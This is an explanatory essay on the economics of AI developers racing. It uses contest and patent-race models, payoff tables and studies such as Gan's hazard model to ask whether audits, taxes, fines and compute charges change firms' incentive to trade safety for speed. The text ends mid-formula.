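# Does regulation that changes AI developers' costs change their incentive to race?

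## What the claim says and what "incentive" means in it

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, compete to release each new generation first. Many researchers, and some of the companies' heads, worry that this competition makes the companies race. Racing means developing faster, or with less safety work, than the firms would choose if they decided together, because each fears losing to a rival. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up, and leaders of rival companies soon voiced support. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when profit-seeking firms could slow down without government. One obstacle they name is that each firm may expect a rival to press ahead if it slows down.

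Most risk management in the AI industry is still voluntary, but a few jurisdictions are making some practices legal requirements (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report*). Many regulations work by changing what a developer pays, through compliance costs, taxes, required safety work, fines or liability. A common objection is that such rules change the numbers in a firm's calculation without changing its incentive to race. Whether that is true may depend on the rule, and it also depends on what "incentive" means.

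An Illinois law is a fairly clean test case. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, and it is the first in the United States to require yearly outside audits of AI developers, according to NPR Illinois' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies this requirement to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and whose revenue passed $500 million in the previous year. From 2028, each must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with the Act's safety and reporting duties. The auditor's pay may not depend on the result.

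Suppose the audit costs each large developer $10 million a year (an invented figure). A developer owes the same amount whether it releases its next model in March or in September. Releasing in March still wins customers who would otherwise have gone to a rival, and the audit clause doesn't make developers wait for the auditor to finish before they release a model. So the audit doesn't reduce any firm's reason to hurry. Another cost in the same Act does rise with speed, because a developer must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. A firm that releases four models a year writes twice as many reports as a firm that releases two. But the extra documentation is a small cost compared with the sales from a new model. OpenAI and Anthropic, two close rivals, both supported the bill, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability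 bill*. Their support is consistent with a cost that puts neither at a disadvantage to the other, though each may have had other reasons.

### Three things the word can mean

People who say that a rule does or does not change "the incentive" may mean the profit motive, the structure of the competition, or the marginal gain from speed.

The profit motive is a firm's aim of maximising its own expected profit. In economics, a firm's payoff is what it ends up with once it and its rivals have all chosen, which here means expected profit. A parameter is a number in that payoff that a rule can change, such as a cost, a tax rate or the size of a fine. Changing a parameter does not change the firm's aim, and it relies on that aim to work, because a firm indifferent to money would ignore a fine.

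Real AI companies may have aims other than profit. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) mostly treat companies as if they cared only about profit, but say they do not find this plausible, because companies are run by people, and people care how their products affect others. They keep the assumption as a worst case because they think the other motives rarely push companies towards carelessness. They also warn that treating companies as pure profit-seekers can help make them so.

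The structure of the competition covers who competes, for what prize, and on what terms. A contest is a competition in which a firm's chance of winning a prize depends on its effort or speed relative to its rivals', and the prize here is the extra value that goes to whichever firm wins commercial leadership. An audit bill that every large firm can easily pay does not change this structure. A cost heavy enough to push a weaker competitor out of the market changes who competes, and that could matter a good deal. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a model in which three competing labs each put 50 percent of their computing power into capability research, while two labs would each put in 11 percent. (The drop is that steep only if total danger, at a given level of research, does not depend on the number of labs.) The Illinois revenue threshold exempts small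 firms from the audit, so the Illinois rule seems unlikely to have this kind of effect.

The marginal gain from speed is the extra earnings a firm expects from going slightly faster, minus the extra cost, if its rivals' speeds don't change. A profit-maximising firm chooses its speed based on this gain. If the firm earns G(s) and pays C(s) at speed s, the marginal gain is G′(s) − C′(s). A cost that is the same at every speed adds nothing to C′(s), so it doesn't affect the marginal gain.

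Suppose a firm expects to gain $40 million by releasing a month sooner. If it owes $10 million for an audit whenever it releases, the extra month is still worth $40 million. A charge of $15 million for each month saved would cut that to $25 million. A fine for accidents can also reduce the gain, even if the rule doesn't mention speed. If the firm would owe $2 billion for a serious accident, and hurrying by a month raises the chance of one by a percentage point, the expected fine rises by $20 million and the month is worth only $20 million. So a rule that raises costs lowers the marginal gain from speed only if the cost grows with speed or with the risk that speed creates.

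### A weak form and a strong form

The weak form of the claim is that firms still maximise profit after a rule changes their costs. This is true of every such rule, almost by definition. The strong form adds that firms therefore race as hard as before. This follows only if the rule leaves the marginal gain from speed unchanged, or changes it too little to matter. The Illinois audit fee meets that condition, but other rules may not.

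A small example with two firms, A and B, shows the gap. Each firm either takes care or races. Each firm's business is worth 5. Every firm that races lowers the value of each business by 1, because racing raises the chance of a catastrophe that would ruin both. A firm that races alone wins a prize of 6. If both race or both take care, each has an even chance of winning the prize, which is worth 3. The firms are identical, so we only need firm A's payoffs.

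| Rule | Both take care | Only A races | Only B races | Both race | A's gain from racing | What the firms do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No rule | 8 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 2 | Both race |
| Audit fee of 1 for each firm | 7 | 9 | 3 | 5 | 2 | Both race |
| Charge of 1 on racing | 8 | 9 | 4 | 5 | 1 | Both race |
| Charge of 3 on racing | 8 | 7 | 4 | 3 | −1 | Both take care |
| Prize cut from 6 to 1 | 5.5 | 5 | 4 | 3.5 | −0.5 | Both take care |

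With no rule, if B takes care, A earns 10 by racing and 8 by taking care. If B races, A earns 6 by racing and 4 by taking care. Racing therefore earns A 2 more whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and earn 6 each, though each would earn 8 if both took care. Both racing is an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no firm can gain by changing only its own choice. If both took care, either firm could earn 2 more by switching to racing, so mutual care is not an equilibrium.

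Adding the audit fee makes both firms poorer in every column but leaves the gain from racing at 2. A charge of 1 on racing halves the gain, and both firms still race. A charge of 3 makes the gain negative, and neither firm races, even though they are as greedy as the firms in the top row. Someone who saw only small charges might conclude that charges never work, because the strong form of the claim looks right when the charge is 1.

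Askell and colleagues give the general condition behind such a table. Let p be the probability a firm assigns to its rival taking care. The firm does better by taking care when

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d,

where a and b are its payoffs from care against a careful and a racing rival, and c and d its payoffs from racing against each. With the numbers from the top row, the right side exceeds the left by exactly 2 whatever p is, so trust in the rival does not help. A flat fee comes off both sides and cancels. A charge on racing comes off the right side only, and any charge above 2 reverses the inequality.

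The example is crude because real firms choose among many speeds and interact repeatedly. Askell and colleagues note that repetition generally makes cooperation easier, because a firm can build trust early and has reason to fear retaliation. A table that covers a single interaction therefore probably understates how likely firms are to cooperate.

A much richer model leads to the same conclusion about the strong form of the claim. Fudenberg and Koh let two firms adjust their speed at every moment. The firms can race or pace, which means holding back capability development so that safety work can keep up. A safety threshold, which represents the progress of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's capability passes the threshold, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When that risk is low, the firms race, and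 no equilibrium in which speeds depend only on the firms' current positions keeps them pacing together permanently. At intermediate risk, racing and pacing are both equilibria. At high risk, pacing is still an equilibrium but unrestrained racing is not. The firms maximise discounted profit in all three cases, so the shift from racing to restraint comes from the size of the danger to their own income. Firms that still maximise profit therefore do not necessarily still race. The result does not show that any particular fine would work, because the firms in the model share the danger, while a fine usually falls on one firm alone.

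### Two views of what a rule has to change

The objection sounds odd to economists in the tradition of Arthur Pigou because, in their view, changing costs is how one changes incentives. Pigou set out the idea in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). He was concerned with externalities, which are effects of an action that fall on others and that the person acting doesn't take into account. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, use the textbook case of a factory that pollutes a river. The government can tax the pollution, and if the tax matches the harm, an owner who cares only about profit will cut pollution because doing so is more profitable. Bryan and Teodoridis explain racing in AI the same way. Firms that collect the rewards of arriving first, and do not pay when the product proves dangerous, will hurry to market whatever the risk.

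This tradition can also point to pharmaceuticals, where being early to market is valuable too, yet companies do not generally compete by skimping on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and market pressure have made firms in older industries bear more of the cost of their failures. The example is suggestive, but drug makers must also win approval before they sell, which limits their speed directly. It is hard to say how much of their restraint comes from the costs and how much from the approval requirement.

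On the opposing view, the pressure to race comes from the prize, so a charge will not help, and only a change to the prize or to the rules of competition will. Gan's paper is the most developed recent case for something close to this. Gan argues that the audits in the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that leading AI companies signed in September 2026, will not slow the race, because each lab "still gains as much from speeding up." In Gan's model, labs do slow down under a common rule (a limit on speed or research effort that binds every competing firm equally), if they all publish their findings at once, or if the prize shrinks. The bottom row of the table shows the effect of a smaller prize. With a prize of 1, firms no longer gain from racing, even without a charge.

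The two views are closer than they sound, since a large enough charge and a small enough prize have the same effect on the marginal gain from speed. They differ on how large the charge would have to be. In the table, a charge for the danger that a racing firm creates for its rival would be 1, and both firms would still race because the prize is worth more to them than the charge. If racing also creates a danger to the public valued at 2, a charge covering both dangers would be 3, and both firms would take care.

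Gan's model has the same pattern on a larger scale. If each lab had to account fully for the hazard its research adds for all the labs, the share of computing power it devotes to research would fall from 50 percent to 3.1 percent, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to 33 percent. This change has a big effect even though it leaves the contest in place, which is evidence against the idea that only the prize matters. Still, a common rule would lower the probability to 6 percent. These figures describe a scenario and are not estimates. They count only the labs' losses, so a charge that also covered the public's losses would be higher.

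Setting such a charge is harder for AI than for a river. Bryan and Teodoridis stress that the nature and size of the harm change as the technology develops, and that regulators know less than the firms do. They also worry about setting the charge too high. A developer does not collect the full social value of a breakthrough, so it might do too little useful research if it had to pay for most of the possible harm. The Illinois penalties are far below that level. CBS News put the maximum at $3 million per violation, which is 0.6 percent of the yearly revenue at which the audit duty begins. A developer owes the penalty for breaking the Act's requirements, none of which limits how fast it can develop AI.

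## Where the pressure to move fast comes from

The charge needed to slow a firm down depends on what the firm gains by being faster. Economists usually study that gain with a model of a contest that is simple enough to solve by hand.

### A contest for one prize

Suppose n firms compete for a prize worth V. Each chooses an amount of effort x, pays c for every unit of effort, and also pays a fixed cost F to take part. A firm's chance of winning equals its share of total effort. (Economists call this a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock.) If the rivals' combined effort is R, a firm expects to earn

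V × x/(x + R) − c × x − F.

One more unit of effort raises the chance of winning by about R/(x + R)², so the marginal gain from effort is V × R/(x + R)² − c. A firm adds effort until this gain falls to zero. The firms are identical, so there is an equilibrium in which they all choose the same x. Then R is (n − 1)x and total effort is nx, and the condition becomes

V(n − 1)/(n²x) = c, which gives x = V(n − 1)/(n²c).

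Each firm spends c × x = V(n − 1)/n² on effort and wins with probability 1/n. Its profit is therefore V/n − V(n − 1)/n² − F, which simplifies to V/n² − F.

With an invented prize of $36 billion, the formulas give these figures:

| Number of firms | Spending on effort per firm ($bn) | Spending by all firms ($bn) | Profit per firm before the fixed cost ($bn) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 9 | 18 | 9 |
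| 3 | 8 | 24 | 4 |
| 4 | 6.75 | 27 | 2.25 |
| 6 | 5 | 30 | 1 |

In the row with three firms, if all three halved their effort, each would still win a third of the time and would save $4 billion. A firm that halved its effort alone would also save $4 billion, but its chance of winning would fall from a third to a fifth, which would lower its expected winnings by $4.8 billion. So no firm halves its effort, and together they spend $24 billion competing for a prize that one of them would have won anyway.

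In AI development, n is the number of companies that can build a leading model, and V is the extra value of commercial leadership. Effort is the computing power and staff time that a company uses to release its next model sooner, and c is the price of those inputs. F covers costs that don't depend on speed, like the Illinois audit fee. F does not appear in the formula for effort, but a high enough F will make some firms drop out.

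The contest model leaves out timing, so a firm can try harder but can't finish earlier. Losers in the model get nothing, whereas the second-best AI company still has customers. Effort doesn't make the prize larger, although faster research presumably creates some value as well as deciding who gets it. The model also leaves out the risk of harm.

### More rivals, more effort?

In the table, each firm spends less as rivals join, while the industry as a whole spends more. Whether each firm's effort falls depends on how it pays for its research. Economists found this in the 1970s and 1980s when studying patent races, in which the first firm to make a discovery takes the reward.

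In *Market structure and innovation* (Loury, 1979), each firm makes a single investment at the start, and a larger investment gives it a better chance of making the discovery in any given month. Each firm invests less when another rival enters, because it pays the full amount whether or not it wins, and its chance of winning is now smaller. Even so, the firms invest more than they would if they decided together.

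In *Market structure and innovation*, Lee and Wilde (1980) replaced the single investment with a running cost that stops as soon as anyone succeeds. In their model, adding a rival makes each firm spend more. A firm that hasn't yet won still has a place in the race, worth W, so winning a prize worth V today gains it V − W. If the prize is worth 100 and the place is worth 40, winning today gains 60. If new rivals cut the value of the place to 20, winning today gains 80, so the firm spends more to win sooner.

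AI developers have both kinds of cost, since they commit to data centres years ahead but pay salaries and electricity bills month by month. So we can't tell from patent-race theory whether a new competitor makes each existing developer work harder. The effect on the industry as a whole is clearer, because in both models extra rivals bring the discovery forward.

Both models also assume that a firm's past research doesn't affect its chance of success today. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, pointed out that no firm can pull ahead under this assumption, so the models predict hard competition to the end. If leads can last, a firm that has fallen behind competes only if it has some way to jump ahead. The pressure to hurry is likely to be strongest among firms that are close together, or that can overtake each other with one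 good AI model.

### Giving up safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), probably the first formal model of competition to build advanced AI, adds the risk of disaster to the race. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions hold it back. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for every team.

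A team also cares who wins. If a rival builds a working AI first, the team loses a fraction e of what its own success would have been worth. Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity". For a company, e is more like the prize for winning, because it measures how much better winning is than having a rival win.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e. The cut also raises the chance of disaster by ε, but only if this team wins, which happens with probability 1/n. The team stops cutting when the gain ε × s × e/μ equals the cost ε/n, so

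s = μ/(en),

or full safety if that formula gives more than 1. With two teams and μ = e = 1, each chooses s = 0.5 and the probability of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. If e falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions and the risk disappears, while five teams still leave a risk of 60 percent.

The number of teams matters because each team is less likely to win when there are more of them. A team that will probably lose has little to fear from its own carelessness, since its shortcuts do harm only if it wins. Those shortcuts also make it more likely to win.

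Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that the risk of disaster is lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. In the example with two teams and μ = e = 1, the risk rises from 50 to 67 percent once each team learns its own capability, because a team that knows it is weak takes more chances. The risk is also 67 percent if everyone's capability is public. Adding teams can increase the danger, but it reduces the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking, because the winner is then likely to be a strong team that didn't need to skimp on safety.

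### What a month of delay is worth

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team chooses how careful to be. Gan's model instead holds safety effort fixed and lets each lab choose how fast to go. It covers the period from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Throughout, each lab puts a constant share of its computing power into capability research and 5 percent into safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers.

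In the model, cutting capability research from a 50 to a 25 percent share delays a lab's arrival from 18 months to about 22. The delay is small because computing power doubles every six months, so a slower lab has more of it when it reaches the later stages.

Delay both lowers and raises the risk of catastrophe. Safety knowledge builds up with time, so a slower lab knows more about safety when it reaches a given level of capability. But it also spends more months at each level, and every month with a dangerous system carries some risk. Gan adds up the risk over the whole period as a cumulative hazard, H, which corresponds to a catastrophe probability of 1 − e^(−H). The "value of a month" is the amount by which one more month of delay reduces H. When labs put half their computing power into research, extra knowledge reduces H by 0.108 a month and extra exposure adds back 0.026, so the value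 of a month is 0.083 after rounding. That would lower a 75 percent probability of catastrophe to about 73 percent.

If safety research produced no knowledge, waiting would only add exposure to risk. A month of delay would then have negative value, and the labs would not slow down even if they decided together.

The next step is to ask how large the value of a month must be before a lab agrees to wait. Gan calls this minimum the lab's hurdle. It depends on four numbers:

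- N is the number of labs, which is 3.
- r is the rate at which a lab discounts later income, 0.25 percent a month.
- π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain at the end of the period, 50 percent.
- κ is the strength of the contest, meaning how much a head start improves a lab's chance of the prize.

Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against any one rival by e^κ. With κ = 0.075, a one-year lead multiplies the odds by about 2.5. A lab a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other then wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third if all three labs are level.

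Arriving a month earlier gains a lab r, because its income comes sooner, and κ(N − 1)π/N, because its odds of the prize improve. In the main scenario these are 0.25 and 2.5 percent of its expected payoff, or 2.75 percent together. On the other side is the danger. Each lab contributes one Nth of the industry's hazard, so when one lab waits a month, the hazard it faces falls by only one Nth of the value of a month. The lab therefore waits only if

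(value of a month)/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N.

Multiplying both sides by N gives the racing hurdle:

value of a month ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

| Part of the hurdle | Formula | Percent a month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discounting | r | 0.25 |
| Hazard externality | (N − 1)r | 0.50 |
| Contest | κ(N − 1)π | 7.5 |
| Total | Nr + κ(N − 1)π | 8.3 |

The hazard externality is the catastrophe risk that a lab's speed creates for others. If the labs decided together, they would take all of that risk into account. They would also gain nothing from racing, because changing speed together leaves each lab's odds of winning the same. Their only reason to hurry would be discounting, so they would accept a month of delay whenever it was worth at least 0.25 percent, while a racing lab would require 33 times as much.

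### How much of this is the contest?

The contest accounts for 7.5 of the 8 percentage points between the two hurdles, but the remaining 0.5 points understate the importance of the hazard externality, because the 7.5 already includes the effect of ignoring other labs' losses. A better chance of the prize is worth only 2.5 percent a month to a lab. This becomes 7.5 in the hurdle because the lab counts only a third of the hazard it creates. Since the two forces multiply each other, there is no single correct way to divide the gap between them.

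Gan deals with this by removing the forces one at a time, in both orders, and measuring how far the probability of catastrophe falls. The probability is 75 percent when the labs race and 6 percent when they coordinate, a gap of 69 percentage points. Removing the contest first lowers the probability to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap. If the labs first count all the hazard they create, the probability falls to 33 percent, as the previous section described, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39 percent of the gap.

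| | Full-speed risk of 75% | Full-speed risk of 25% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe probability if labs race | 75% | 25% |
| Catastrophe probability if labs coordinate | 6% | 4% |
| Racing hurdle, percent a month | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| Part of the gap that closes when the contest goes first | 91% | 69% |
| Part that closes when the contest goes after the hazard externality | 39% | 20% |
| Average of these two figures | 65% | 44% |

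In the second column, the hazard externality accounts for more of the gap, on average, than the contest does. So someone who thinks the danger is moderate has more reason to expect good results from making labs pay for the risks they create, while someone who thinks it is extreme has more reason to try to reduce the prize for winning.

The scenario's 18 months and 75 percent are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes that racing labs put half their computing power into research and sets κ at whatever value makes that the equilibrium, so the strength of the contest is chosen to fit an assumed speed. The result is best read as a conditional statement. If labs do move this fast despite this much danger, impatience and the hazard externality together account for only 0.75 of the 8.3 percent, and something else must account for the rest. Gan attributes the rest to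 the contest, but overconfidence about safety could produce the same behaviour, and so could revenue from customers along the way, which the model leaves out.

The result hardly changes if the assumed racing speed is different. With a research share of 25 or 75 percent, removing the contest first still closes 90 to 92 percent of the gap. The assumed danger matters much more. If the risk at full speed is below about 11.8 percent, no value of κ fits, because a month of delay is then worth so little that labs would go faster than the assumed speed even with no prize to win. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5 to 10 percent. Those surveys did not assume a full-speed takeoff, so the comparable figure should be higher, but it could still be below 11.8 percent, where the contest isn't needed to explain the race.

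### Racing for a prize of negative value

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety while competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of being first, while spending on safety lowers the risk that AGI causes a catastrophe. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises.

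They also find that the expected value to a firm of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative once the number of firms passes a critical level. Firms still race above that level. Dziuda explained why to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so once others are racing, it may as well take part and hope to win.

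An invented example with two firms shows how racing can be rational. Suppose whoever builds AGI has an even chance of causing a catastrophe that costs each firm 10. If the AGI works, its builder earns 6. Building it is then worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 10 = −2, so a firm with no rival does better not to build it. If a rival is going to build it regardless, a firm that stays out can expect −5, while a firm that joins the race and wins half the time can expect −5 + 0.25 × 6 = −3.5. The firm therefore does better by racing. The expected loss of 5 from a catastrophe is the same whether or not it races, so that loss doesn't affect its choice. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues more generally that a shared catastrophe cancels out of each side's decision in the AGI race.

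The loss cancels completely only if the firm's own choice doesn't affect the danger. In Gan's model, a lab that slows down makes everyone a little safer, so the danger still reduces its incentive to race, but by only 1/N of the full amount. In the two-firm example, each firm would get 0 if both stayed out and −2 if it built AGI alone, so each races only because it expects the other to.

The models differ on how much the number of rivals matters. In Gan's, the hurdle rises from 5.0 percent a month with two labs to 8.3 with three and 10.6 with four. If each new lab adds its own hazard instead of sharing a fixed total, the contest part of the hurdle is largest with three labs and then falls, although total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the three economists, models players who push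 an unsafe activity towards an unknown threshold beyond which none of them survives. Having at least two competitors creates the danger, but adding more makes them less reckless. So the models support limiting the number of AI companies less strongly than they support the claim that rivalry itself creates pressure.

### Evidence from a real race

Structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, also race, and the quality of their work can be measured unusually well. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. Spending longer on a structure usually improves it but raises the risk that another team will publish first. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) used this setting to test whether competition makes researchers rush.

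Their data come from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where nearly all such structures end up. From about 129,000 structures solved by X-ray crystallography between 1971 and 2018, they kept the 20,434 that were the first of their kind and had complete quality scores. The archive calculates or checks these scores, so researchers can't inflate them. Hill and Stein estimated each protein's scientific potential by predicting how many citations its structure would attract, using only facts known beforehand, such as how many papers had already discussed the protein. They counted a project as a race if a second team had deposited the same structure, or a very similar one, before the first team's became public.

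Protein structures at the 90th percentile of potential were 4 percentage points, or 60 percent, more likely to be part of a race than those at the 10th percentile. Researchers finished the high-potential structures more than two months faster, and the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

Hill and Stein tested whether quality falls on important proteins because those proteins are harder to solve. Adjusting for the size of the molecule made little difference. They also looked at publicly funded "structural genomics" groups, whose job is to map a wide variety of proteins and who care less about publishing first. Only about 20 percent of these groups' structures appear in a journal, compared with more than 80 percent of everyone else's. The quality of their structures fell less on important proteins than other researchers' did, but it should have fallen just as much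 if difficulty were the explanation. In a separate survey experiment across several sciences, Hill and Stein randomly varied how competitive a project seemed. Researchers who believed they had strong competition said they would work faster and run fewer quality checks.

Of the evidence here, the comparison between structural genomics groups and ordinary laboratories comes closest to changing the reward for being first while keeping the work the same. The test is imperfect because the groups also differ in funding and mission. But it supports the idea that this reward causes some of the rushing, even in a field where coming second still earns a good part of the credit.

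The damage in structural biology is limited. Later teams eventually made up most of the lost quality, at an estimated cost of $2.3 to $6.6 billion since 1971, assuming $120,000 to redo a typical structure. A flawed protein structure also doesn't threaten the rival laboratory. The study is good evidence that people trade quality for speed when they fear losing a race, but we can't infer from it whether AI developers would hold back when an error might ruin them too.

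Scientists also seem to worry more than they should about being beaten to a result. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), another paper by Hill and Stein, measures what a team loses by coming second. Projects that come second are nearly 20 percent less likely to appear in a top journal, according to a summary by iSchools, an association of university information schools. The 877 structural biologists Hill and Stein surveyed put their chance of being beaten at 27 percent on average, and greatly overestimated both that chance and how much they would lose. A firm likewise chooses its speed based on what it believes a head start is worth. If AI developers make the same mistake, they are racing harder than the actual value of a head start justifies, and a charge set to match that value would be too small to stop them.

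## Compliance costs, taxes and the price of computing power

A rule can change the fixed cost, the price of effort or the prize in the contest from the previous section, and each change affects the firms' speed differently. Suppose the prize is 100, each unit of effort costs 1 and three firms compete. Each firm then chooses an effort of 22.2 and has a one-in-three chance of winning, so its expected profit is 33.3 − 22.2 = 11.1. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

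| Rule | Firms left | Effort per firm | Total effort | Total spending on effort | Profit per firm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No rule | 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| Fixed cost of 5 | 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 6.1 |
| Fixed cost of 12 | 2 | 25 | 50 | 50 | 13 |
| 30% tax on profit | 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 7.8 |
| 30% tax on the prize | 3 | 15.6 | 46.7 | 46.7 | 7.8 |
| Price of effort doubled | 3 | 11.1 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 11.1 |

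### Fixed costs and exit

A fixed cost of 5 lowers each firm's profit but leaves its effort at 22.2. A fixed cost of 12 is more than the 11.1 each firm would earn before paying it, so one of the three drops out. If the other two kept their effort at 22.2, one more unit of effort would bring each of them 1.125 and cost 1, so each raises its effort to 25.

Total effort still falls, from 66.7 to 50. The exit reduces the danger if the danger comes from the total amount of research, but increases it if the danger comes from how fast the leading firms go, because each remaining firm puts in an eighth more effort than before.

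The two remaining firms also each earn more after paying the fixed cost than they did without the rule, 13 instead of 11.1. They would gain from any fixed cost between 11.1 and 13.9. So a firm that is confident of surviving may have a selfish reason to support expensive regulation. If the fixed cost is above 25, only one firm can cover it, and in this model that firm wins with almost no effort because it has no rival. A real monopolist would still want to release products, since it earns nothing from a model it keeps in the laboratory.

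Fixed costs can also keep new firms out. If a fourth firm joined the original three, each would earn 6.25 before the fixed cost. A fixed cost of 7 would therefore stop the fourth firm from entering, while the other three would stay and try as hard as before. Total effort would remain at 66.7 instead of rising to 75.

### Taxes on profit and taxes on the prize

A tax on profit does not change firms' effort if they can deduct all their costs. With a 30 percent tax, a firm keeps 70 percent of its profit, and the effort that maximises profit also maximises 70 percent of it.

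This result holds only if the losers can deduct their costs too. A large company can deduct the cost of a failed AI project from its other income, but a start-up with no other income can't. Suppose the winner pays 30 percent tax on the prize minus its own costs, while the losers get nothing back. Effort then falls to 18.7, because the tax reduces the winner's gain but not the losers' losses. So an ordinary corporate tax may slow a start-up a little more than it slows a company with other profitable businesses.

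A 30 percent tax on the prize, with no deductions, cuts the prize to 70 and effort to 15.6. It leaves each firm with the same profit as the profit tax does, 7.8, but raises 30 for the government instead of 10. The extra 20 is money the firms would have spent on effort under the profit tax. The prize tax therefore looks attractive, but a government would have to separate the extra value of commercial leadership from the rest of a company's income. A tax on all revenue would be easier to collect, but it would also fall on useful sales that have nothing to do with the race.

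### Firms that want to win more than they want profit

The people who run AI companies may care about being first for its own sake. Economists have modelled a race to build the first general AI by assuming that each firm maximises its chance of winning, as long as it breaks even on average.

Suppose a firm that invests x, against a rival that invests y, succeeds with probability

0.8 × x/(20 + x + y).

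The 0.8 is the highest chance of success that the firm's technology allows. The 20 is the difficulty of the research, which can make the firm fail even if it has no rival. The prize is again 100. A firm without a rival breaks even when 80x/(20 + x) = x, which gives x = 60, so a firm that cares only about winning invests 60. A firm that maximised profit would invest 20.

The strongest firm then competes alone. Suppose a second firm is identical except that its best chance is 0.7. It could break even only if the two firms invested a total of 50 or less, and its rival has already invested 60, so it stays out. If the stronger firm wanted profit and invested only 20, the weaker firm could enter. The stronger firm would then cut its investment to 8.75 and the weaker one would invest 41.25, for a total of 50. A leader that wants profit therefore spends less itself, but this doesn't necessarily restrain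 the race.

For the firm that wants only to win, a 30 percent tax on the prize reduces investment from 60 to 36, a larger proportional cut than in the basic contest. Its chance of success falls from 60 to 51 percent. At a tax of 75 percent, the firm cannot break even at any level of investment, so it gives up. A tax on profit with full deductions would not change its investment either, because a firm that was breaking even before the tax still breaks even after it.

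The same economists propose taxing the winner according to how safe its AI is, from nothing for a fully safe system up to 100 percent for the most dangerous one. This would give firms a reason to take care as well as to slow down, but it would work only if the government could measure safety while it could still collect the tax. Firms could also move to a country with a lower tax. The economists acknowledge this problem but think it may be manageable for now, because a handful of countries do most of the advanced research.

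### Making each unit of effort dearer

A charge on computing power differs from a fixed cost because a firm that tries harder pays more. In the basic contest, doubling the price of effort halves each firm's effort, from 22.2 to 11.1. Each firm still spends 22.2, wins a third of the time and earns 11.1. A 10 percent increase in the price reduces effort by about 9 percent.

The firms slow down, which counts against the strong form of the claim that costs never change the incentive to race. But they still race, spending two-thirds of the prize on competing for it.

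The length of the delay a charge would cause is less certain. In Gan's model, a lab that halves the share of computing power it puts into capability research finishes the race only about four months later. The price of computing power also tends to fall as chips improve. If it halved every two years, for example, a tax that doubled the price would make firms pay what they would have paid two years earlier. The price would then keep falling unless the government kept raising the tax.

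A charge that applies to only one firm has a different effect, and the effect depends on how many rivals the firm has. Start with two firms that each choose an effort of 25, then double the price for one of them. If the prices are c₁ and c₂, the first firm's effort is

x₁ = V × c₂/(c₁ + c₂)²,

and the second firm's is the same with c₁ on top. With prices of 2 and 1, effort falls to 11.1 for the firm that pays more and to 22.2 for its rival. The rival slows down slightly because it has a weaker opponent to beat. It now wins two-thirds of the time, and its profit rises from 25 to 44.4, while the other firm's falls to 11.1.

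With three firms, doubling the price of computing power for one makes it drop out. The other two then each speed up from 22.2 to 25, as they did when a fixed cost drove a firm out. If there are several foreign companies, a government that taxes computing power at home may therefore slow its own companies and speed up the foreign ones.

Fixed charges affect speed only by leading firms to enter or leave the race, while charges on each unit of effort slow every firm that pays them. Neither reduces the value of getting ahead of a rival, but a tax on the prize does. If the prize is worth 100, raising the chance of winning from a third to 40 percent is worth 6.7, with or without either charge. A 30 percent tax on the prize lowers that value to 4.7.

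### Does dearer computing power make AI safer?

In the basic contest, less effort is an improvement, but AI developers also use computing power to make their systems safe. If computing power becomes more expensive, they may cut safety work as well as the work they do to compete. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) ask which of these cuts has the larger effect.

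In their model, each firm buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. If it uses P for performance and S for safety, it achieves

performance p = B × P^β,

safety s = A × S^α / p^θ.

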